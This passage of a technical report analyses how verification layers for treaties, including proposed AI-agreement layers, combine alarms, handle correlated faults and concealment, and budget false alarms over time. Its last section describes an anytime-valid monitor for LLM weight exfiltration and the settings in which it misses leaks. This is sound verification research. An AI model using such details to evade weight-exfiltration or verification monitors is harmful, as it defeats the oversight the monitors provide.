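Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that the search becomes much harder without conditional independence. Their problem has two sensors, each with a finite list of possible readings, and a table of the joint probabilities of those readings. Each sensor turns its reading into one bit, and the centre combines the two bits with an AND rule. The task is to decide whether any pair of sensor rules keeps the probability of a wrong finding below a given number.

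They showed that this problem is *NP-complete*. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a power of their size, and such a method for one would yield a method for all of them. Size here is the number of possible readings, with the number of sensors fixed at two. The result still holds if the centre uses a different rule or can choose the best one, and even if the two readings together would settle the matter with certainty.

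Under conditional independence the same problem is easy, because only threshold rules need checking. If two sensors each have 20 possible readings, each has 21 threshold rules, which makes 441 pairs to check. Without independence, the search may have to cover all 2⁴⁰ pairs of rules, about 1.1 trillion.

Tsitsiklis gives an example of why thresholds can fail. Suppose two layers read the same dial, which has four positions in rising order of suspicion. If one layer reports whether the position is in the lower half and the other reports whether it is odd, the centre can work out the exact position. If each reports only whether the dial is above some threshold, the centre can distinguish at most three groups. The exact position may matter if the centre also has evidence of its own.

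The proof concerns the design of the layers' own rules. Once those rules are fixed and the centre knows the joint probabilities of the layers' reports, interpreting the alarms is easy, because two layers can produce only four patterns. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledge that their result is about the worst case, so many practical problems may be easier.

### Identical layers with different thresholds

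When there are only a few layers, even identical ones can need different thresholds. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, gives an example with two identical, independent sensors whose readings can be 1, 2 or 3. In treaty terms, these readings have probabilities of 80, 20 and 0 per cent under compliance and one third each under violation. Compliance and violation are equally likely beforehand, and the aim is to be wrong as rarely as possible.

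If both sensors are set to alarm on a 2 or a 3, the centre is wrong 23.6 per cent of the time. If both are set to alarm only on a 3, it is wrong 22.2 per cent of the time. The best arrangement gives one sensor each threshold and has the centre alarm if either sensor does, which lowers the error to 21.1 per cent. This works partly because the readings are so coarse. Two sensors with the low threshold raise too many false alarms, and two with the high threshold miss too much. No threshold lies between, so using one of each provides a middle setting.

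The gain in this example is about one percentage point, and it shrinks in larger systems. Tsitsiklis proved that as the number of identical, conditionally independent sensors grows, giving them all the same threshold does not slow the exponential fall in the error probability. This holds whether the goal is to minimize overall error or to minimize misses at a fixed P_F. The theorem covers only the rate of the fall, so a shared threshold may still perform somewhat worse with a given number of sensors. In a later survey, he reports numerical experiments in which the loss was often small or zero, and writes that the threshold derived from the theory for large numbers of sensors performed very well with about ten.

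The centre may need layers with more kinds of threshold when it has more kinds of finding to distinguish. Tsitsiklis showed that large systems choosing among M hypotheses may need up to M(M − 1)/2 different local rules. A treaty body that had to tell compliance from two types of violation might therefore want three groups of layers, each with its own rule, even if all the equipment were identical.

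The choice of shared threshold still matters. Tsitsiklis tested the natural rule that each sensor should alarm whenever its reading is more probable under violation than under compliance. At a fixed P_F, he found cases in which misses fell more slowly than under the best threshold by an arbitrarily large factor.

### The counting rules at the same false alarm probability

These results allow a fair comparison of OR, AND and the rules between them. The comparison uses the same six identical layers, with readings centred 2.31 standard deviations higher under violation than under compliance. For each rule, the layers share a threshold that gives a P_F of 0.57 per cent, the figure for 2-of-6 in the original example.

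| Rule | Layer threshold | Layer p_F | Layer p_D | P_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 3.11 | 0.1% | 21% | 76% |
| 2-of-6 | 2.05 | 2.0% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3-of-6 | 1.48 | 6.9% | 80% | 98.2% |
| 4-of-6 | 1.04 | 15% | 90% | 98.3% |
| 5-of-6 | 0.64 | 26% | 95% | 97.0% |
| AND | 0.20 | 42% | 98% | 90% |

When every layer kept the same threshold, the OR rule detected nearly everything and the AND rule almost nothing. At equal false alarm probability (P_F), AND detects more than OR, but both detect less than any rule between them.

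OR does badly because moderate readings never trigger an alarm, however many there are. If four layers each returned a reading of 2.5, those readings together would be about 250,000 times as probable under violation as under compliance, yet OR would not raise an alarm. Under AND, one low reading prevents an alarm even if the other five are high. Each layer fails to alarm in only 1.7 per cent of violations, but requiring all six to alarm means missing about one violation in ten.

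On P_D alone, 3-of-6 and 4-of-6 are practically tied for first place. But 4-of-6 produces an average of about 0.9 layer alarms per complying site-year, compared with 0.42 for 3-of-6 and 0.12 for 2-of-6. AND produces the most, at 2.5. If each layer's alarms stay confidential and take no resources to process, these differences don't matter. If the alarms leak, or if an inspector must visit the site after each one, 2-of-6 may well be the better choice, even though it misses violations two percentage points more often.

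The ranking also assumes that all six layers can detect the violation. If only one can, OR still does best, but with these thresholds it catches the violation 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for 2-of-6 and 3 per cent for 3-of-6. If the parties knew in advance which layer could detect the violation and gave it the whole false alarm allowance, that layer would catch the violation 41 per cent of the time.

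## What happens when the layers are not independent?

Nearly all the calculations so far assumed that the layers are conditionally independent. That assumption can fail in two ways. When the state is complying, one event can set off several layers at once, which changes P_F. Such events include a software fault, a power failure, or a mistake in the state's declaration that makes both the inventory and the camera record look wrong. When the state is violating the treaty, one act of concealment can keep several layers from raising an alarm, which changes P_D. For instance, the state might move the work to an undeclared building that none of the instruments monitor. A system can have either problem without the other, so a good record at compliant sites is no evidence that a violator cannot hide from every layer at once.

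### A fault that sets off every layer

Take the six-layer example again, and suppose that in 1 per cent of complying site-years a shared fault sets off all six layers. Each layer's p_F is still 0.02, so about half of its false alarms now come from the fault. If c is the probability of the fault, then in years without one each layer alarms independently with probability

q = (p_F − c) / (1 − c) = 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101

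and for any counting rule

P_F = c + (1 − c) × P(at least k of n alarm, each with probability q)

| Rule | P_F if independent | P_F with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| 2-of-6 | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.015% | 1.00% |
| 4-of-6 | about 2 in a million | 1.00% |
| AND | about 6 in 100 billion | 1.00% |

The OR rule improves because the same number of layer alarms is now concentrated in fewer years. Every other rule gets worse, and none can bring P_F below 1 per cent, because the shared fault triggers them all. With independent layers, moving from 2-of-6 to 3-of-6 divided the false alarm probability by 37. With the shared fault, the same change removes only about an eighth of the false alarms and still lowers the detection probability by 14 percentage points. Adding layers that share the fault doesn't help either. The P_F of 4-of-12, which was 0.007 per cent with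 independent layers, also rises to 1 per cent.

Agreement between layers therefore adds evidence only to the extent that the layers are independent. The IAEA glossary similarly notes that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which stays the same each time. Reactor engineers call the equivalent problem in control equipment a common cause failure, which is the subject of the IAEA's *Protecting Against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009).

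### One act of concealment that silences every layer

The same model works for violations. Suppose the state silences all six layers in 10 per cent of violations, and the layers alarm independently in the other 90 per cent. If each layer's overall p_D stays at 0.6, its probability of alarming in that 90 per cent is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

| Rule | P_D if independent | P_D with shared concealment |
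|---|---|---|
| OR | 99.6% | 89.9% |
| 2-of-6 | 95.9% | 88.4% |
| 3-of-6 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 4-of-6 | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| AND | 4.7% | 7.9% |

This time OR loses most. Its share of missed violations rises about 25-fold, from 0.4 to 10.1 per cent. If shared concealment has probability s, no counting rule can have a P_D above 1 − s, here 90 per cent, however many layers of the same kind the parties add. Adding a seventh layer that the concealment also defeats raises OR's P_D from 89.9 to 90.0 per cent, while adding one with the same p_D of 0.6 that the concealment does not affect raises it to 96.0 per cent.

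Shared concealment also makes silence weaker evidence of compliance. Six silent layers are about 216 times as probable under compliance as under violation if the layers are independent, but only about 9 times as probable if concealment is shared.

Treating concealment as random overstates how well the monitors can detect violations. A state that knows how to suppress alarms from every layer will presumably do so each time, and one that has taken control of the layers can also make them send false reports.

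Dependence between the layers does not show up in their separate records. If c were 0.02 and s were 0.4, all six layers would always alarm together or stay silent together, and every counting rule would have a P_F of 2 per cent and a P_D of 60 per cent, the same as a single layer. Tests of each layer alone would still give a p_F of 0.02 and a p_D of 0.6.

### When more alarms are weaker evidence

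A shared fault also changes how the central body should interpret the number of alarms. The next table gives the likelihood ratio for each count, assuming the layers are independent when there is a violation. In the last column, the shared fault trips each layer with probability 0.9 instead of always tripping all six.

| Layers that alarm | Independent | Fault trips all six | Fault trips each with probability 0.9 |
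|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 25 | 95 | 78 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 14,000 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 135,000 | 2 million | 320 |
| 5 | 10 million | 300 million | 53 |
| 6 | 730 million | 4.7 | 8.8 |

In both fault columns, six alarms are much weaker evidence than two. In the last column, which shows the more realistic fault, the evidence is strongest at three alarms and weakens with each further alarm.

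Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. In the experimental data they used, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent. They then added a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent and the chance of bias is 1 per cent, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 per cent certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They also cite a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that a defendant was acquitted if the judges unanimously condemned him to death.

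A treaty body that followed the likelihood ratio strictly would adopt something like the Sanhedrin's rule. At the threshold of 9.9 from the earlier examples, and with a fault that trips all six layers, it would raise an alarm when two to five layers alarmed but not when all six did. P_F would fall from 1.15 to 0.15 per cent, and P_D from 95.9 to 91.2 per cent. But this rule is not monotone, so a violator could avoid an alarm by setting off every layer.

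A better response to six alarms is to look for the fault. The IAEA collects "state of health" data from its equipment, which can show a malfunction or tampering early. If the power log shows an outage, the central body can set aside the alarms that coincide with it and apply the 2-of-6 rule to the rest. This lowers P_F to about 0.15 per cent with little loss of detection. An inspector should still visit after an outage, because otherwise states would learn to cause outages.

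This works because the layers in the model become independent again once the central body knows whether the fault occurred. *On Quantizer Design for Distributed Bayesian Estimation in Sensor Networks* (2014) uses a general version of this idea, in which a hidden variable accounts for all the dependence between sensors. The power supply is one such variable and is easy to observe, but a shared software error is harder to see because every instrument may report that it is working normally.

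### The best rule for correlated reports

The best rule still alarms when the likelihood ratio of the whole pattern of reports is high enough, because the Neyman-Pearson lemma does not require independence. But the central body can no longer calculate that ratio by multiplying the layers' separate ratios. Drakopoulos and Lee (1991), in *Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions*, derived the best rule for layers with fixed thresholds. They described the correlation with a finite list of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a third layer alarms given that the first two have. They also studied a simpler case in which a single number sets the degree of correlation, and found that as the correlation rises, the system performs worse and adding detectors helps less.

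Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems*, wrote the rule in terms of correlation coefficients, using a formula called the *Bahadur-Lazarsfeld expansion*. It starts by rescaling each layer's report. Let u be 1 if the layer alarms and 0 if it is silent, and let p be its probability of alarming. Then

z = (u − p) / √[p(1 − p)]

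has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a layer with p_F = 0.02, an alarm under compliance becomes +7 and silence becomes −1/7. The probability of a whole pattern is

P(pattern) = P(pattern if independent) × [1 + Σ r_ij z_i z_j + Σ r_ijk z_i z_j z_k + … + r_12…n z_1 z_2 … z_n]

Each r is the average of the product of the z's that follow it, and there is one r for every pair of layers, every trio, and so on up to the full set. In the shared-fault example, r for any pair is 0.495. Two independent layers would alarm together with probability 0.0004. The bracket for two alarms is 1 + 0.495 × 7 × 7, or about 25, which raises the probability to 0.0101.

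Write B_D for the bracket under violation and B_F for the bracket under compliance. The system alarms when

weighted sum of the reports + ln(B_D / B_F) ≥ ln k

where the weighted sum is the one Chair and Varshney derived for independent layers. If every r is zero, both brackets equal 1 and their rule is all that remains.

The rule is hard to apply because it needs so many coefficients. Six layers have 15 pairs, 20 trios, 15 sets of four, six sets of five and one set of six, and each of these 57 groups has its own correlation coefficient. Adding the six alarm probabilities gives 63 numbers under compliance, and the rule needs another 63 under violation. A seventh layer would raise the total from 126 to 254.

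Veeramachaneni and Osadciw (2007), in *Design of Distributed Detection Systems with Correlated Heterogeneous Sensors*, note that engineers can often ignore the coefficients for sets of three or more layers, but doing so gives badly wrong results for the shared fault. If the central body keeps only the coefficients for the 15 pairs, the formula puts the probability of six simultaneous false alarms at about 2 in 100 million, when the true probability is 1 in 100. The formula also gives a negative probability for exactly one false alarm.

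Treaty monitors could rarely estimate the probability of a shared fault. A fault with a probability of 1 per cent per site-year has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 site-years of compliance, or six years of monitoring at 50 sites. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, reaching the same chance takes 3,000 site-years, or 60 years at those 50 sites. Even a fault that rare makes the false alarm probability (P_F) of the 3-of-6 rule about seven times as high as it would be if the layers were independent.

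Estimates of how the layers behave are less reliable under violation than under compliance, because confirmed violations are few and monitors mostly know about the ones that some layer caught. Concealment that defeats all six layers triggers no alarm, so the record will understate its probability, which limits how high the probability of detection can be.

Engineers have looked for ways around the shortage of data. In *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas*, Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018) note that the joint statistics of sensors are generally not available in advance. Their method models each sensor separately, then builds up the dependence from pairwise links, some of them conditional on other sensors. Six sensors require 15 links. The method can represent complicated dependence, but it still needs enough data to fit the links. *Adaptive fusion of correlated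 local decisions* (1998) describes an algorithm that learns the conditional probabilities as it runs. This algorithm is better suited to a radar network that makes thousands of decisions than to a treaty body that may make one serious finding in a decade.

The common-cause model needs only one extra number under compliance and one under violation. Experts could at least debate these numbers and test how sensitive the results are to them. But the parties have to assume they have identified the shared causes that matter.

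### Why a layer can no longer rely on its own likelihood ratio

Dependence also changes what each layer should report. Viswanathan and Varshney note that the best test for a layer is then no longer a threshold on its own likelihood ratio. The layer's reading now also gives information about the other layers' readings, and so about whether its alarm will determine the combined decision.

Suppose the system alarms only when both of its layers do, and each layer's reading is low, medium or a spike. Under compliance, a power fault makes both layers spike in 1 per cent of years. In other years, each layer independently has a 2 per cent chance of reading medium and otherwise reads low. Under violation, each layer independently has a 30 per cent chance of reading medium and a 30 per cent chance of spiking. A spike has a likelihood ratio of 30 and a medium reading about 15, so any layer judging by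 its own likelihood ratio would alarm on spikes first.

If both layers alarm only on spikes, the system has a P_F of 1 per cent and a P_D of 9 per cent. If one layer alarms on medium readings and spikes while the other alarms only on medium readings, P_F is 0.04 per cent and P_D is 18 per cent. The second arrangement produces fewer false alarms and detects more violations, even though one layer does not alarm on its most suspicious reading. A spike in one layer is good evidence by itself, but when nothing is wrong, it is likely to coincide with a spike in the other layer.

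Even simple cases can produce strange rules. Willett, Swaszek and Blum (2000), in *The good, bad, and ugly*, studied two sensors with correlated bell-shaped noise and a violation that shifts their average readings. For some values of the shifts and the correlation, one threshold per sensor is still best. For others, the best arrangement ignores one sensor or gives it two thresholds, and sometimes the centre should alarm only if exactly one sensor does, which leads to decisions they call "bizarre".

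Dependence can also be useful if the centre receives the readings themselves. For example, when rain brings down natural radioactivity, readings rise on both a radiation monitor at a gate and another 200 metres away. Subtracting one reading from the other removes most of the rain's effect and leaves the signal from anything passing through the gate. If the monitors sent only yes-or-no alarms, the centre would lose most of the information it needs to make this correction.

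### Looking for shared causes

Since the parties will seldom have the data to measure dependence, they have to look for its causes. They can list what each layer needs to work, including its suppliers, software, power, data and staff, and mark anything that more than one layer needs. Two instruments on one satellite, for example, both depend on that satellite. The list should also include the people who interpret the evidence, because an analyst who knows that one layer has alarmed may read an ambiguous result from another as confirmation. Having separate analysts read each layer's data without seeing the others' results would help prevent this.

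The proposal that supplied the number six for the running example shows what such a list might turn up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "largely independent" layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors that record, for instance, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews of staff
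- national intelligence activities

These layers rest on quite different technologies and people, but they overlap in some places. The taps and the analog sensors may both need trusted computing clusters to analyse their data. The whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on what the staff know and whether they are loyal to the violator, and intelligence agencies may rely on some of the same people. Calling the layers "largely independent" is a judgement about their design, since nobody has measured how often they would fail together and many of the technologies do not exist yet.

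The original paper sorts the six layers into three groups: one on-chip, two off-chip and three personnel-based. Suppose, as an extreme case, that layers in the same group always agree. An alarm from either of the larger groups then satisfies 2-of-6 by itself, so P_F is 4.0 per cent, seven times the figure for independent layers, and P_D is 84 per cent. A rule that requires alarms from two different groups has a P_F of 0.12 per cent and a P_D of 65 per cent. The real dependence presumably lies between this extreme and full independence. If a treaty requires two alarms for corroboration, it should at least specify which pairs of layers count.

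A list of components does not show faults that arise only when the parts work together. The IAEA requires validation of an integrated system even if each component has already passed, and it may bring in outside experts to assess the security of its equipment. A treaty body could go further and run joint exercises with every layer switched on. At a complying site, testers would cut the power, install a faulty update or submit a mistaken declaration, then count how many layers alarm. A team would also try to hide a staged violation from all the layers at once. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and *red teaming*, in which people play the violator.

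Red-team exercises are good at finding a shared weakness but much worse at ruling one out. If at least one layer raises an alarm in each of 20 staged violations, the probability that a violation evades every layer could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 staged violations, again with at least one alarm in each. The result would still apply only to the methods the red team tried, and a state planning a real violation would have strong reason to keep its best method out of the exercise.

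## How do false alarms add up over many sites and many years?

In the six-layer example, the 2-of-6 rule has a false alarm probability, P_F, of 0.57 per cent per site-year. An agreement that covers 200 sites for ten years has 2,000 site-years. If every state complies throughout, the expected number of false system alarms is 2,000 × P_F, or about 11, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − P_F)^2000, or more than 99.9 per cent.

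| Rule | P_F | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 11.4% | 228 | almost certain |
| 2-of-6 | 0.57% | 11 | 99.999% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.015% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 4-of-6 | about 2 in a million | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The last column assumes that site-years are independent, but the expected number of false alarms doesn't depend on that assumption. If a faulty software update causes many of the false alarms, they will come in bunches, with quiet years in between.

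States with more sites are also more likely to face false alarms. Under the 2-of-6 rule, a complying state with one site has a 5.5 per cent chance of a false alarm in ten years, while one with 50 sites has a 94 per cent chance. The states with the most sites therefore have the strongest reason to insist on a low P_F.

Suppose the parties want the chance of any false alarm in the ten years to stay below 5 per cent. P_F must then be below 0.0026 per cent, or 1 in 39,000. Under OR, each layer's p_F must be below about 1 in 234,000. Raising the layers' thresholds meets these limits but lowers detection. For the six identical layers of the running example, the effect is:

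| Rule | P_D at P_F = 0.57% | P_D at P_F = 0.0026% |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 76% | 9% |
| 2-of-6 | 96% | 45% |
| 3-of-6 | 98% | 67% |
| 4-of-6 | 98% | 74% |
| 5-of-6 | 97% | 72% |
| AND | 90% | 58% |

Even the best counting rule now misses about one violation in four.

### How nuclear accountants set the alarm line

In nuclear safeguards, each test has its own alarm limit. One such test is the material balance, which compares a plant's books with its measured stock. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, put its limit at two to three standard deviations. If only apparent losses trigger alarms, a plant with no real loss exceeds the limit on average once in 44 balances at two standard deviations and once in 741 at three. Over 2,000 balances, that is about 46 false alarms at the lower limit and about 3 at the higher. Reducing the rate to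 1 in 39,000 would take a limit of 4.05 standard deviations.

The false alarm rate at a limit that high depends heavily on the error model. Analysts assume a bell curve because a balance combines many measurement errors, and Burr and colleagues explain that the sum of many errors tends towards that shape. The approximation is usually least reliable far from the centre. Analysts also have to estimate the standard deviation, and the IAEA glossary notes that they traditionally treat the estimate as the true value. If the true value is 10 per cent higher than the estimate, false alarms rise about 2.4-fold at a limit of 3 and 4.5-fold at a limit of 4.05. Errors of that size are plausible. For one gamma-ray method, Burr and colleagues report a random error of about 1 per cent or less when estimated from known error sources, but 2 to 4 per cent when estimated by comparing real measurements on uranium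 drums.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards proposed a value for the false alarm probability in 1977, along with values for the amount of material that matters, the time to detection and the detection probability. The agency accepted all four as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

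At the agency's usual false alarm rate of 1 per cent per test, 2,000 tests at honest plants would produce about 20 false alarms. More frequent testing would produce more. The agency aims to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor within a month. Cochran argues that even this is too slow, because a state could turn the metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. Monthly tests at 200 sites, each with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, would produce about 240 false alarms in ten years. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm over those ten years below 5 per cent would require a p_F of about 1 in 470,000 per test.

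These figures are for what the glossary calls *variables tests*, which measure a quantity on a continuous scale, such as the weight of a container. An *attributes test* has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a seal shows signs of tampering. The IAEA says that analysts often simplify their calculations by assuming that attributes tests make no mistakes, though some sample-size calculations allow for them. The assumption is harmless for one seal, but errors add up in a large system. If inspectors check 20 seals per site-year and wrongly report tampering once in 10,000 checks, 2,000 site-years produce four false findings. Even a correct finding that a seal is broken can mislead, because people sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency, as the glossary notes.

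### Two tests under one limit

*Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) examines two tests that share a single false alarm limit. The first checks the material balance, which relies on the operator's own measurements. The second compares a sample of those measurements with the inspectors' and scales up the difference. If either result exceeds its threshold, further investigation follows, so this is an OR rule with two layers.

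The parties agree on a total false alarm probability, P_F, and the inspectorate divides it between the tests. If p₁ and p₂ are the false alarm probabilities of the two tests and the tests are independent, then

1 − P_F = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For a total of 5 per cent divided equally, each test gets 2.53 per cent. But the tests are not independent, because the operator's measurements enter both. The general equation replaces the product with the joint probability that both results stay below their thresholds:

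1 − P_F = P(balance ≤ s₁ and difference ≤ s₂ | compliance)

where s₁ and s₂ are the thresholds. If the two results were perfectly correlated, P_F would equal the larger of p₁ and p₂, and each test could use the full 5 per cent. With a perfect negative correlation, P_F would be p₁ + p₂ and each test would get 2.50 per cent. The sum is also the most that P_F can ever be, whatever the dependence, a result known as *Bonferroni's inequality*.

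Avenhaus and Nakicenovic showed that the correlation in their problem is negative. The correct share therefore lies between 2.50 and 2.53 per cent, and the simple equation is good enough. They found that it was also good enough for the detection probability in a worked example, a plant near Buffalo, New York, that separated plutonium from used fuel. Dividing the false alarm probability about equally worked best there against a diverter who took the material in the least detectable way.

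The second test weakens the first because the two share the 5 per cent false alarm allowance. At the Buffalo plant, the material balance over six months had a standard deviation of 4.1 kilograms of plutonium. The balance test would catch a loss of 10 kilograms 78 per cent of the time with the full allowance, but 68 per cent of the time with half of it. The inspectorate accepts this lower detection rate because only the second test can catch an operator who falsifies the data.

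The false alarm limit in this analysis covers one plant for one six-month period. If the inspectorate allows the same 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in every period, an honest plant has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

### Spreading a budget over the years

Bonferroni's inequality gives the simplest way to control the total. The parties fix an *error budget*, such as a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm, and divide it among all the tests. Split equally over 2,000 site-years, this gives each 0.0025 per cent. The method works whether or not the tests are independent. The shares can also be unequal, as long as the parties fix them before seeing the evidence, so sites where a violation would do most harm could get more of the budget.

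A treaty without an end date cannot divide its budget equally, because there is no last year to divide by. It could spend half of the remaining budget each year, or start a new budget every year. For the same six layers under 4-of-6, with 200 sites, the choices compare as follows:

| How the parties spend the budget | P_D in year 1 | P_D in year 10 | Chance of any false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
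| 5% spread evenly over ten years | 74% | 74% | 5% |
| Half of the remaining 5% each year | 85% | 37% | 5% |
| A new 5% every year | 89% | 89% | 40% |

Halving the false alarm budget each year is a poor choice for a treaty because a state that knows the schedule can wait to cheat until detection is weaker. A fixed budget of 5 per cent a year gives the best detection, and the resulting 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a decade may be tolerable. But the parties should then describe the limit as yearly, since readers could otherwise take "5 per cent" as the limit for the whole treaty.

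deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated the same choice for AI systems that need certification again and again. The error he budgets for is certifying a system that fails too often. This is the mirror image of a false alarm, but the arithmetic of the budget is the same. Each of 5,000 simulated sequences had 24 rounds, with an audit of 400 trials in each round. On average, 70 per cent of the systems were acceptable, with a failure rate of 2 per cent, and the rest failed exactly at the 5 per cent limit.

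| Schedule | Sequences with any false certification | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 21% |
| A new 5% each round | 23% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

By the last four rounds, a system would pass under the halving schedule only if it had no failures in 400 trials. An acceptable system has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of doing this. All the data are synthetic, and the percentages would change with a different mix of systems.

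### Controlling the share of false alarms

*Alpha-investing*, the third schedule, has a different aim. It limits the share of findings that are false, which statisticians call the *false discovery rate*, and lets the chance of any false finding grow. It works like a bank account. Each test spends some of the balance, and each positive finding earns some back. The version that deVadoss uses guarantees that

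expected false findings / (expected findings + 0.95) ≤ 0.05

In his simulation this ratio was 0.027, well within the limit, although a third of the sequences contained a false certification.

In a treaty, the findings would be system alarms. If every state complies, all alarms are false, and the formula allows an expected 0.05 false alarms over the life of the agreement, which is no larger than an ordinary 5 per cent budget. Each expected true alarm raises that allowance by about one nineteenth of a false alarm. If 20 of the 2,000 site-years contained violations, the formula would allow about one false alarm in total, and the 4-of-6 rule could detect 92 per cent of violations instead of 74 per cent.

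This method would suit a treaty with many violations better than one with few. In the simulation, most rounds involved an acceptable system, so certifications kept replenishing the error allowance. A treaty body that watched mostly complying states would rarely replenish its allowance and would soon have little left. The method is also hard to defend to an innocent state, because the number of false alarms the system may raise depends on how many other states it catches cheating. The guarantee is an average and does not give the probability that a particular alarm is real.

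### Adding up small discrepancies

A yearly test starts afresh each time, so a state that takes a little every year may never exceed the limit. The IAEA therefore also looks at trends and at the cumulative total of unaccounted material. A *cumulative-sum test* turns this idea into an alarm rule. Let x be the latest material balance in standard deviations. After each period the running sum S becomes

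S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.5)

and the system alarms when S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum fall on average when nothing is missing and rise when the average loss is more than half a standard deviation. The sum never goes below zero, so years of good behaviour do not build up credit that a violator could use later.

The usual measure of such a test is its *average run length*, the average number of periods before it alarms. This should be long under compliance and short under violation. With h at about 4.8, the run length under compliance is about the same as for a single-balance test with a limit of three standard deviations:

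| Average discrepancy per period (standard deviations) | Periods to alarm, single balance | Periods to alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 741 | about 740 |
| 0.25 | 336 | about 120 |
| 1 | 44 | about 10 |
| 3 | 2 | about 2.5 |

At the Buffalo plant, one standard deviation was 4.1 kilograms of plutonium per half-year. If a diverter took that much every half-year, the cumulative-sum test would typically alarm after five years, when about 41 kilograms would be gone. The single-balance test would take 22 years on average, and about 180 kilograms would be gone by then. Cochran quotes an estimate that 10 kilograms is enough for about two bombs, so even the cumulative-sum test is far too slow by that measure. It is also slightly slower than the single-balance test when the loss is large and sudden.

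The discrepancy in the second row, a quarter of a standard deviation in every period, could come from a small theft or from a badly calibrated scale. At a plant where nothing is stolen, a scale error of that size makes the cumulative-sum test raise false alarms about six times as often as it would with an accurate scale, and the single-balance test about twice as often. The run lengths also assume that successive balances are independent. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic thought this a fair approximation at the Buffalo plant, where errors in measuring the stock left at the end of a period were small compared with errors in measuring what passed through.

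Even with a long average run length, false alarms keep accumulating for as long as the treaty lasts. If 200 honest sites each close one balance a year and the average run length is 740 periods, there will be roughly one false alarm every four years across all the sites.

### Limits that hold for ever

Some tests do limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues and however often someone checks the result. They keep a running score called an *e-process*. The score starts at 1, and each new piece of evidence multiplies it by a factor whose average under compliance, given everything seen so far, is at most 1. *Ville's inequality* then states that

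P(the score ever reaches 1/α | compliance) ≤ α

If an alarm goes off when the score reaches 200, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 in 200. Suppose monitoring stops when the score reaches 200. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by factors that average at most 1, so its average cannot rise above 1. That average is at least 200 times the probability of reaching 200, so the probability is at most 1 in 200.

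Likelihood ratios are suitable factors because they average 1 under compliance. In the running example, an alarm from a layer has a ratio of 30 and silence has a ratio of about 0.41. A layer at a compliant site alarms with probability 0.02 and stays silent with probability 0.98, so the average ratio is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. With 200 sites, an alarm limit of 4,000 per site keeps the chance of a false alarm ever occurring at any of them below 5 per cent.

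If a state violates the treaty every year from the first, the score reaches 4,000 in the first year when at least four of the six layers alarm, which happens 54 per cent of the time. The chance of detection by the end of the second year is 94 per cent. But a year in which no layer alarms multiplies the score by about 0.005. If the violation begins after one such year, the chance of detecting it in its first year drops to 23 per cent, and after two such years to 5 per cent. A monitor that multiplies likelihood ratios from the start of the treaty therefore becomes very slow to detect violations that begin later.

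Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, avoid this by leaving the score unchanged unless earlier evidence suggests an excess of suspicious events. Their monitor checks whether a server that runs a language model is leaking the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced. A trusted computer repeats each request and compares the outputs, but even honest outputs can disagree because of small numerical differences between machines. Across the four models tested, 41 to 87 per cent of honest responses contained at least one disagreement, so a rule that raised an alarm at the first disagreement would be useless.

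The monitor records whether a response contains a disagreement above each of seven thresholds, keeps a score for each threshold and averages the scores. For each model, 125 honest responses set the thresholds and another 125 gave upper bounds on how often honest responses exceed them. The alarm limit of 200 contributes 0.5 per cent to the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the risk that the estimated bounds are too low adds another 0.5 per cent, for a total of 1 per cent.

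The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated honest streams of 250 responses for each model. In the easier of two leak settings, it caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. In the harder setting, it caught every stream in three of the twelve combinations of model and leak rate, and none within 250 responses in six. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied an earlier rule that judges each *token* (a word or part of a word) separately, and set it to alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. It alarmed on nearly every honest stream and caught none of the leaks in the easier setting.

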